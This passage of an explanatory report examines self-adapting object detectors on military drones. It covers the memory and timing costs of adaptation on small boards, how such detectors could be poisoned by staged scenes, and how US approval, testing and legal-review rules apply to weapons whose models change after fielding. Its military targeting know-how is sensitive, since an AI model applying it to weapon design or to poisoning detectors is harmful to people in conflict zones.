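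Sharing updates across a fleet could spread the damage. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on federated test-time personalisation, in which many devices adapt their own models and pool the updates. If drones did the same, an opponent who controlled the scene in front of one drone might affect others that had never been there.

The four attack studies show that ordinary-looking inputs can carry an attack, and that protection against random errors does not guarantee protection against deliberate ones. None of the studies poisoned a detector, put a physical object in front of a camera, attacked a fielded military system, or tested decoys, smoke or camouflage. Their success rates therefore can't be read as the chance that an opponent would succeed against a drone.

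An opponent can also interfere with adaptation or retraining before fielding by staging scenes for the cameras that collect the training images. Tests of the finished model should reveal a general loss of accuracy, but they could miss a targeted attack like the one from 2026 unless the test images happened to include the opponent's marking.

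## Whether adaptation fits the hardware of uncrewed systems

Researchers usually test adaptation on desktop or server graphics cards. A small drone is more likely to carry a compact board like the Jetson Orin Nano, whose processor and graphics chip share 8 gigabytes of memory. A method that works on a desktop may be too slow on such a board or not fit in its memory.

### What adaptation adds to the work

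A detector in ordinary use makes one forward pass, in which each layer processes the output of earlier layers. The software can delete these outputs, called activations, once no later layer needs them. Adaptation can add four costs:

- *Stored activations.* To work out how each weight should change, the software has to keep activations until the update. Ma, Kwon and Ma (2025), in *EmbodiTTA*, measured this with a ResNet-50 image classifier. Without adaptation, it needed 242 megabytes for one image and 809 for 64 images at once. With a gradient-based method called EATA-C, it needed 506 and 6,228.
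- *A backward pass.* The software works back through the layers from the loss to the weights. In a test on a Jetson NX board in *AdaShadow* (2024), this took more than half of the total time.
- *A second network.* A teacher and student need two sets of weights and two forward passes. For a detector with 40 million parameters, at four bytes each, the teacher takes up another 160 megabytes.
- *Low-precision weights.* Engineers often store weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory and time, a step called quantisation. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, the 256 available values are about 0.008 apart. Rounding then cancels an update of 0.0001. The software could collect small updates in a full-precision copy of the weights, but that gives up much of the memory saving.

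### A budget of 33 milliseconds

A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, so a detector that takes 20 milliseconds per frame can keep up. If adapting on each frame triples that time to 60 milliseconds, the detector processes only about 17 frames per second and misses the other 13. To adapt on every frame, it would need an inference time without adaptation of no more than 11 milliseconds.

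If the detector already takes the full 33 milliseconds between frames, adaptation raises this to 100 milliseconds and the detector misses two frames out of three. A drone flying at 20 metres per second then travels 2 metres between detections instead of 0.67 metres.

Some small computers have no time left for adaptation after running the detector. *Global-Local MAV Detection under Challenging Conditions based on Appearance and Motion* (2023) reports that YOLOv5s, a small detector, runs at 28.5 frames per second on a Jetson Xavier NX, or 35 milliseconds per frame. In *TOD* (2021), only the smallest of four YOLOv4 versions met the 33-millisecond limit on a Jetson Nano. Newer boards are faster, but developers may use the extra speed for a larger detector or sharper images.

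### Measurements on small computers

Three studies measured adaptation on small boards, all with classifiers. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) used a Raspberry Pi 4B and a Jetson Orin Nano. On the Pi, peak memory rose by 5% with T3A, which adjusts only the final layer, and by 8% with SHOT, the most accurate method in most of the study's tests. Small images may explain these modest increases. Those in CIFAR-10-C, one of the study's two image sets, are 32 pixels wide, so the model and software probably take up most of the memory.

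Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested what happens when images don't wait for the computer. Batches arrive at a fixed rate, and the computer misses some if it is still busy. The score is

score = share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches

The table shows results for a small ResNet-18 classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5. Inference took about half a second per batch, and new batches arrived at the same rate. The second column gives the extra time adaptation took, as a multiple of inference time.

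| Adaptation | Extra time | Accuracy without a time limit | Batches processed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.3% | 100% | 61.3% |
| New normalisation statistics (AdaBN) | 0 | 77.2% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Tent | 2.7 | 79.7% | 30% | 24.0% |
| ETA | 2.7 | 79.7% | 31% | 24.1% |
| SHOT-IM | 6.0 | 65.4% | 16% | 12.0% |
| SAR | 6.1 | 78.2% | 15% | 12.0% |

The last four methods, which use gradients, all did far worse than no adaptation under the time limit. Tent processed only 30% of the batches, so it would have needed an accuracy of about 200% on those to match the unadapted model. When batches arrived a quarter as often, Tent kept up and scored 79.7%, slightly better than AdaBN.

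*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) describes tests of a 6-bit vision transformer on a Jetson Orin Nano, where memory was the main obstacle. With batches of 64 images, the methods that use only forward passes peaked at 1.60 to 1.75 gigabytes, while none of the four gradient-based methods fit in memory. The table gives peak memory in megabytes. Its accuracy figures were measured on a desktop graphics card, also with batches of 64. QuAR is the team's own forward-only method.

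| Adaptation | Memory, 64 images | Memory, 16 images | Time, 16 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,603 | 909 | 1.0× | 47.7% |
| QuAR | 1,603 | 910 | 1.1× | 54.4% |
| Tent | Did not fit | About 3,300 | 1.9× | 50.1% |
| EATA | Did not fit | About 3,300 | 1.9× | 52.8% |
| SAR | Did not fit | About 3,300 | 3.8× | 49.8% |
| SPA | Did not fit | Did not fit | – | 59.1% |

SPA was the most accurate, but the board could run it on only one image at a time. When the team retried Tent with 32 images, the whole board reset. The board's graphics chip shares memory with the operating system, so running out of memory can stop everything, which on a drone might include the flight software. The team avoided further resets by capping the adaptation software's memory.

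Smaller batches save memory but can ruin accuracy. In tests by Ma's team on corrupted ImageNet photographs, EATA-C's accuracy was 31.9% with batches of 16 but 1.0% with single images. The unadapted model's accuracy was 26.9%.

### What this means for detectors

Deshmukh and colleagues note that researchers have barely explored test-time adaptation for detection, and measurements on small boards are rarer still. *EdgeMA* (2023) reports one of the few, for a lightweight YOLOv4 detector processing an hour of traffic video at 25 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier. Retraining a fifth of the detector's parameters took 192 seconds, during which the camera delivered 4,800 frames. The detector still averaged 52 frames per second, so it kept up with the video. But when the scene changed, accuracy dropped for three to five minutes until the update took effect. A drone flying at 20 metres per second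 would cover 3.6 to 6 kilometres in that time.

The classifier results can be scaled roughly to detectors by image size. A classifier usually works on images of 224 × 224 pixels and a detector often on 640 × 640, about eight times as many pixels. Two detector images therefore have about as many pixels as the 16 classifier images that took 3.3 gigabytes in Cha's test. With a similar network, adapting on even one or two frames at a time could use much of a small board's memory.

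### Correcting the features without a backward pass

Forward-only methods avoid most of these costs. QuAR corrects the values in each channel just before the quantised network rounds them:

corrected x = ½ × x + ½ × [(x − μ_now) × σ_train ÷ σ_now + μ_train]

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, in training and in recent images. In the earlier example, fog lowered the value at a car's edge from 18 to 10. The part in square brackets restores the value to 18, while QuAR raises it only halfway, to 14. Cha and colleagues found that a full correction was less accurate because estimates from recent images are noisy.

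The correction matters more in a quantised network because the rounding steps don't change with the weather. If the steps are 0.5 apart and a channel runs from −4 to 4 in training, it uses 17 levels. If fog narrows the range to between −2 and 2, the channel uses only nine, and some differences between objects disappear.

QuAR needs only 0.17 megabytes of extra memory and leaves the weights unchanged. It changed accuracy on undamaged photographs by at most 0.4 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 6.7 points with the vision transformer, but by only 1.3 with a ResNet-50, a type of backbone many detectors use. Cha's team simulated the low-precision arithmetic in floating point, so speeds on a true low-precision system could differ.

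*CoDA* (Kwon, Gong and colleagues, due to appear at a conference in May 2027) prepares the model for this kind of correction in advance. It trains a quantised classifier on slightly smoothed images, so that the classifier relies more on shapes than on fine texture. In use, it updates only the normalisation statistics. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, an 8-bit ResNet-50 with CoDA took 16.6 seconds for 16 images and scored 36.7%. The full-precision model took 17.6 seconds and scored 27.7% without adaptation, and took 40.0 seconds and scored 38.6% with Tent. CoDA came within 1.9 percentage points of Tent's accuracy in less than half the time, but still took about a second per image.

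These savings may not carry over to detectors. AdaBN, which performed best on the Raspberry Pi 5, recomputes normalisation statistics, and doing so halved a Faster R-CNN's average score on Pascal-C.

BCA+, which stores confident detections instead of training, improved detection. In an image-recognition test by Zhou and colleagues, it used 805 megabytes of memory, compared with 753 for the unadapted model and 21,396 for a method that trains prompts. However, BCA+ works with Grounding DINO, which may be too slow for an uncrewed vehicle even without adaptation. It took 213 milliseconds per image when Gao and colleagues ran it unadapted on a desktop graphics card.

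### Updating fewer layers, less often

Training only a few weights saves less memory than one might expect. Tent updates only the normalisation weights, yet it needed more than three times as much memory as QuAR because the backward pass must still run through the network to reach them. Updating only the last layers lets the backward pass stop early, but fog and darkness also distort the features that earlier layers produce.

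Some methods save memory by choosing what to update. In Ma's comparison with batches of 16, MECTA scored 33.2% using 1,231 megabytes, while EATA-C scored lower using 1,728 megabytes. L-TTA, which trains only the first layers, used 1,250 megabytes but scored 26.6%, no better than the unadapted model.

The detector can instead save time by adapting only every few frames. If inference takes 20 of the 33 milliseconds available per frame and each update adds 40, the detector has 13 milliseconds left per frame, which is enough for an update every third frame. Frames that arrive during an update wait briefly. This doesn't work if inference already takes all 33 milliseconds.

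EmbodiTTA, the method by Ma's team, adapts only when conditions seem to have changed:

1. The software keeps a running average of the entropy of the predictions, in which each new image counts for 0.5%.
2. If the average rises well above its normal range, the software collects a few hundred images.
3. It compares them with several stored sets of normalisation layers, each suited to different conditions, and loads the closest match.
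4. It updates the normalisation statistics in forward passes, then trains the normalisation weights on small batches.

On a Jetson Orin Nano, EmbodiTTA processed 10,000 images in 239 seconds, compared with 453 for EATA-C, and used 47% less energy. When the task was to assign a class to every pixel in simulated driving scenes, EmbodiTTA raised the overlap between predicted and true areas from 27.3% to 31.1% at night and from 17.7% to 25.2% in fog.

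One drawback of EmbodiTTA is its delay. It took an average of 459 images to detect a change, or about 15 seconds at 30 frames per second, and then needed more images to adapt. It may also miss failures in which the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence, because entropy then stays low.

Stopping adaptation too early can leave a model less accurate than it was before adaptation. Sreeram and colleagues limited each method's total adaptation time, as an operator might to save a drone's battery, and then froze the model. With one second on a desktop graphics card, five of six gradient-based methods had 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. They had discarded the normalisation statistics from training and had processed too few images to replace them. With four seconds, five of the six were more accurate than the unadapted model.

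### Adapting between sorties

A ground station can adapt the detector after the vehicle returns, using the images it recorded. The vehicle then flies with a frozen model, so adaptation adds no computation in flight. The station can run a full teacher and student, with the original training pictures if available, or use a labeller too large to run on a drone.

Danilowski and colleagues also favour adapting the model periodically and then freezing it, but on the device itself. On noisy images, SHOT multiplied the classifier's accuracy by 1.74 with 256 images and by 2.74 with 8,192, so a whole sortie's images are more useful than a short burst. When the images mixed several kinds of corruption, no method improved accuracy significantly, and SHOT often reduced it. A ground crew may therefore do better to sort the recordings by condition and adapt separate detectors for fog and night.

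Moving the images by hand on a memory card is also faster than sending them. An hour of recording at one picture per second produces 3,600 pictures, which the two-megabit link from the earlier examples would need eight hours to send. A crew can remove the card in a minute or two.

### Power, heat and jamming on three kinds of vehicle

None of these studies measured heat, or tested adaptation on a military vehicle or under jamming, so the power figures below are only illustrations.

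On a small drone, flying uses most of the energy. If the motors draw 150 watts and the computer 10, adaptation that adds five watts shortens a 30-minute flight by about a minute. Heat may matter more, because a small drone has little room for cooling and computers slow down when they overheat. If the computer runs a quarter slower, inference takes 40 milliseconds instead of 30, which is too slow to keep up with the camera. Forward-only correction is therefore the most practical choice in flight.

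Jamming doesn't affect methods that run on board, and operators can still collect recordings from a drone that returns. Jamming may stop a drone on a one-way mission from sending its recordings, so its operators could instead load several sets of normalisation layers before launch. For a ResNet-50, each set is only 480 kilobytes, which the two-megabit link can send in about two seconds when it works.

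A ground vehicle can carry a larger computer, but it may have to watch a road for hours with its engine off. A 1,000 watt-hour battery would run a 50-watt computer for 20 hours, but only about 13 if constant adaptation raised the load to 75 watts. Adapting only when conditions change would recover much of the lost running time. A case sealed against dust also traps heat, especially in the sun. If jamming cuts off the vehicle for days, it could run slower self-training on its own recordings while parked. However, those recordings may show the same few objects for hours, and several adaptation methods collapsed in that situation.

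A larger aircraft may have kilowatts of electrical power and room for a server-class graphics card. It could run teacher and student models in flight, with a frozen copy of the original detector for comparison. Cooling still needs planning, because thin air at high altitude carries away less heat. If jamming prevents the ground station from sending an update, the aircraft can still adapt its detector on board.

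## Who may approve a model that changes after fielding

A military normally tests a detector before fielding it, and an official approves it based on the results. Those results describe the weights that were tested, but a detector that adapts in use changes its weights at the first update, perhaps a second after take-off.

Two drones that start with the same detector can also end up with different ones. If one flies over a foggy motorway for a week and the other over a forest, they learn from different images, so a fleet of 50 drones may contain 50 models. The differences can be large. In the SHIFT test described earlier, a detector that adapted in use lost more than half of its score in clear weather.

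Not every adapting detector is hard to test. A frozen detector computes

boxes = f(image, approved weights)

and so does a method such as VLOD-TTA, which adapts to one image and then resets. Earlier images have no effect on its output, so engineers can test it like any frozen detector. A detector that keeps its updates computes

boxes = f(image, approved weights, earlier images)

and no test can cover every possible series of earlier images.

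The length of this memory also affects testing. Suppose a drone's detector re-estimates its normalisation statistics in fog, using a running average in which each new image counts for 1%. An image loses 99% of its weight in the average after about 460 more images. At one image per second, that takes less than eight minutes, so testers can concentrate on short sequences. If the detector instead retrains its weights with a teacher and student, an early mistake can affect the next pseudo-labels and grow rather than fade.

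An approver could keep the model frozen, require a new test after every change, approve a range of changes in advance, or allow changes and keep evaluating the model.

### Keeping the model frozen

Civil aviation authorities have so far worked mainly with models that stay fixed after approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish training before approval and excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer has a much clearer route to approval with a fixed model, though neither document shows that learning in flight can never be safe.

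Freezing the model would rule out both versions of the drone's detector. The approver would know exactly which model was flying, but the drone might miss vehicles in fog that a self-adjusting detector would find. Broad training before fielding reduces this risk, as does fast retraining of the kind the US Navy has tried. The developer could also build in a correction that uses only the current image, and test it as part of the frozen detector.

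### Retesting after every change

The main US rule on changes to autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It has separate requirements for testing and for approval by senior officials.

The testing requirement covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. After initial operational testing, any change must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features.

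Only autonomous weapons need senior review, and some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships are exempt. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

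A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A weapon approved for clear weather might need a new review before use in fog, even if its detector's weights had not changed.

The rules that apply to the foggy drone depend on what its detector does:

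- If the drone is unarmed, the directive does not apply to it.
- If the detector suggests targets and an operator selects them, the weapon is semi-autonomous. Changes need testing but no senior review.
- If the weapon selects and engages targets itself, changes need testing, and substantial ones need a new senior review unless an exemption applies.

The middle category may include some very capable weapons. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that can act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because military doctrine keeps an operator in charge.

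The directive does not specify whether new weights count as a new algorithm. "Algorithm" could mean the adaptation procedure, which stays the same however far the weights move, or the whole calculation that turns an image into boxes, which changes with every update. The first reading could allow a weapon's model to drift far from the one officials approved. Under the other, officials could receive a new request every second. Most single updates are too small to be "substantial" and so would not need a request, but a thousand of them can add up to a large change.

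The testing requirement is also hard to apply. The directive requires more testing of each new "operating state", which it defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Normalisation statistics are such a vector, so, read literally, the directive would require a new test of the detector whenever the fog thickened. The drafters may have been thinking of modes such as searching and tracking, but machine learning has long been part of the discussion. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive's first version to November 2012, and earlier editions of that primer gave machine learning as an example of a change that would require new testing.

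Outsiders can learn little from past decisions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review process. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the testing requirement still applies. Congress has since addressed notification of such waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

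People cannot retest a detector after every update in flight, but software could do some of the testing. If the drone carried 500 labelled images and processed each in 20 milliseconds, a test would take ten seconds. A detector that adapted every second would change ten times during the test. The drone could instead adapt a spare copy, stop updating it during the test, and switch to it only if it passed.

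Even a good automatic test will let some harmful updates through. If it passes 1% of them, and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 100 harmful updates is 63%.

If the drone's model retrains its weights, people could test the new model between flights. The drone would fly with a frozen model, and the unit would release new versions more often. The directive seems to suit this approach best. It requires officials to verify, before fielding, that people can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

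### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the department until September 3 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan. Anyone seeking approval should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 text.

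The memorandum calls for military AI that is robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Adaptation is meant to achieve this. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which is harder if the system keeps changing.

The memorandum also requires safeguards so that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore couldn't secretly send new weights to a fleet. An adversary could also modify a self-adjusting detector by poisoning it, so the approver would have reason to ask for evidence that the detector can resist poisoning. The memorandum does not say whether approving an adaptation procedure counts as approving every change it makes.

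Some in Congress worried that revising the rules quickly would weaken testing. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if the new rules compressed testing and evaluation.

On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require weapons to record target selection and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would make the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds. Under the 2023 directive, the office already oversees standards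 for testing changes made after the first operational tests, so a self-adjusting detector would add to its work.

A separate Pentagon instruction on software took effect on September 8. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that it requires officials to check an AI capability's performance before deployment and monitor it continuously in operation. A person must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. That rule concerns code written with AI, but if officials applied the same principle to model weights, a person would have to approve any safety-critical update a detector made to itself in flight.

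### Approving a range of changes in advance

US medical-device law already allows regulators to approve some changes to a device before they happen. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

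The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people make, so it does not rule out learning in service.

A similar plan could work under Directive 3000.09, because a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside the earlier approval. Officials could include a specified range of adaptation in that approval. They would still have to decide what testing each change needed.

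For the version that re-estimates its normalisation statistics, the plan could limit each channel's mean and standard deviation. In the earlier fog example, the channel's mean fell from 10 to 6 and its standard deviation from 4 to 2. Suppose the plan allowed a mean between 4 and 16 and a standard deviation between 1.6 and 6. The detector could then adapt fully to this fog, and a car's edge would give the correct signal of 2.

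But these limits would also allow harmful changes. The large lorry in the earlier example moved the statistics to 9 and 3, and the opponent's images moved them to 7 and about 3.5. Both pairs are within the limits and closer to the clear-weather values than the correct fog statistics are, yet they cut the signal from the car's edge to 0.33 and 0.85 respectively. So measuring how far the statistics have moved isn't enough to judge whether an adaptation is good.

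Narrower limits reduce the possible harm but also the benefit. If the plan kept the mean at 8 or above and the standard deviation at 3 or above, the car's edge in fog could not exceed 0.67, a third of its proper signal. The approver would need to see how the detector performed at the limits of the allowed range as well as in typical fog.

Limits are harder to set for the version that retrains its weights. They work well in a very simple model, such as the earlier example where adaptation trained one number, b, and added it to every object's score. A positive score meant "car" and a negative one "truck". If the plan kept b between −0.5 and 0.5, no object with an initial score below −0.5 or above 0.5 could change class, so the truck that started at −1 would remain a truck.

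A detector with 40 million weights has no such simple rule, because a small change to many weights can greatly alter some bounding boxes. The plan could restrict training to certain layers and cap the total change, but the approver would still have to rely mainly on tests of what the detector finds.

The medical comparison has limits too. A hospital can often compare a device's output with a later diagnosis, but a drone crew may never learn which vehicles the detector missed. A military opponent also has a reason to look for harmful changes that the plan allows.

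### Evaluating the model after fielding

Evaluation needs to continue after fielding because earlier tests can't settle everything. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because systems change so quickly that testers struggle to generalise from particular results. The guidebook supports "continuous validation" of learning systems in the field, and says that formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can complement physical tests. Engineers could use them to prove that the software always enforces a limit on adaptation, but this would not prove that the detector finds vehicles.

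A 2023 National Academies report on testing AI for the US Air Force already treated testing as work that continues throughout a system's life.

The US Army is now reorganising its testing along these lines. Gaydon, who commands the Army Test and Evaluation Command, and Barrett, a senior official in one of its organisations, admit in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (2026) that testing costs too much and takes too long. The command now tries to collect evidence throughout a programme, including from suppliers, laboratories and ordinary unit training. It has merged the Army Evaluation Center and the Operational Test Command into one Operational Evaluation Command.

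Gaydon and Barrett say that evaluators give first results within seven days of an operational event and publish a full report within 60 days. That is fast for a new vehicle but slow for a self-adjusting detector. A drone that flies two hours a day and adapts once a second makes about 50,000 updates in seven days and 432,000 in 60 days. By the time the report was published, the drone would have replaced the weights that were tested. Gaydon and Barrett's examples are air-defence systems, and they do not discuss models that learn in service.

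Evaluators could still judge the adaptation procedure. For the version that re-estimates its statistics, a crew could save images from foggy flights, label a sample, and compare the adapted detector with a frozen one on that sample. If the adapted detector found fewer vehicles, the unit could switch adaptation off or tighten its limits before the next flight.

The same comparison would work for the version that retrains its weights, but the delay matters more because errors can build up from one flight to the next. The unit could restore the approved weights after each flight and reuse the adapted ones only after evaluating them.

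Under the 2023 directive, continuous evaluation also can't replace approval before fielding. For weapons that need senior review, officials must verify that a monitoring system is in place to identify and address changes in the environment, the input data and the weapon's use. Evaluation after fielding would help meet that requirement, but the weapon would still have to pass its initial tests.

### Legal review of a weapon that learns

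Lawyers review whether a weapon's use would be legal, separately from the tests of whether it works. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the treaty to decide whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews says they should also cover modified weapons.

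The United States, unlike Britain, is not a party to the protocol, but the Department of Defense directive also requires legal reviews when the US military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

Learning makes this review harder because the detector may lose a legally important ability after approval. Suppose a weapon is designed to hold fire when its detector recognises an ambulance. In the earlier invented example, the detector labelled half of the ambulances before self-training and none after two rounds. A lawyer who saw only the results from before self-training would not know that the safeguard could fail, so the review would have to cover how adaptation can affect the recognition of protected objects.

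British and NATO policies also stress human responsibility. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, cites "appropriate human oversight" in Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 and NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Neither phrase specifies how much a model may change before someone must review it again.

A weapon designer could reduce the legal risk by limiting what adaptation controls. The self-adjusting detector might flag possible vehicles in fog, while an operator decided which ones to engage. The weapon could also keep a separate frozen detector for protected objects and hold fire whenever either detector found one. Adaptation could not then remove this safeguard, but the frozen detector might still miss an ambulance in fog.

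### What an approver could ask for

To test the adaptation procedure, testers should run the detector through many sequences of conditions, because its results depend on what it has already seen. With 20 combinations of weather and light, there are 6,840 possible sequences of three different combinations that a flight could pass through. Nobody can test them all, but testers can choose a sample that reflects expected missions and add difficult cases, such as long convoys, decoys and a return to clear weather.

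They also need to define failure in advance. For example, a run might count as a failure if the share of vehicles the adapted detector finds ever falls five percentage points below the frozen detector's share. If 60 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.9% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Runs that reuse the same footage are not independent, and short runs can miss a slow decline like the one in Song's fog test.

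The developer should specify what may change in the detector, by how much, and how many updates the detector may make before a reset. The software that enforces these limits should be separate from the part that learns, so that adaptation can't alter it.

Investigators need logs that show which model produced a particular box. For a two-hour flight, saving all 40 million weights once a second would take about 1.15 terabytes, while saving only a ResNet-50's normalisation layers would take about 3.5 gigabytes. For the version that retrains its weights, the drone could save the starting weights, the images and any random choices, so that engineers can repeat the updates afterwards. At two megabytes each, the images would take about 14 gigabytes. The developer should show that repeating the updates produces the same weights.

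The drone should carry a protected copy of the approved weights and be able to roll back to them without a data link. Testers should check this rollback during adaptation, when memory and computing time are scarcest. Operators need to know how well the approved detector works in fog, because after a rollback they may have to fly higher or lower, rely on another sensor or end the mission.

The approval should name who may switch adaptation off and who may allow it again. A drone crew may need to switch it off immediately, but restarting it can wait until somebody has studied the logs.
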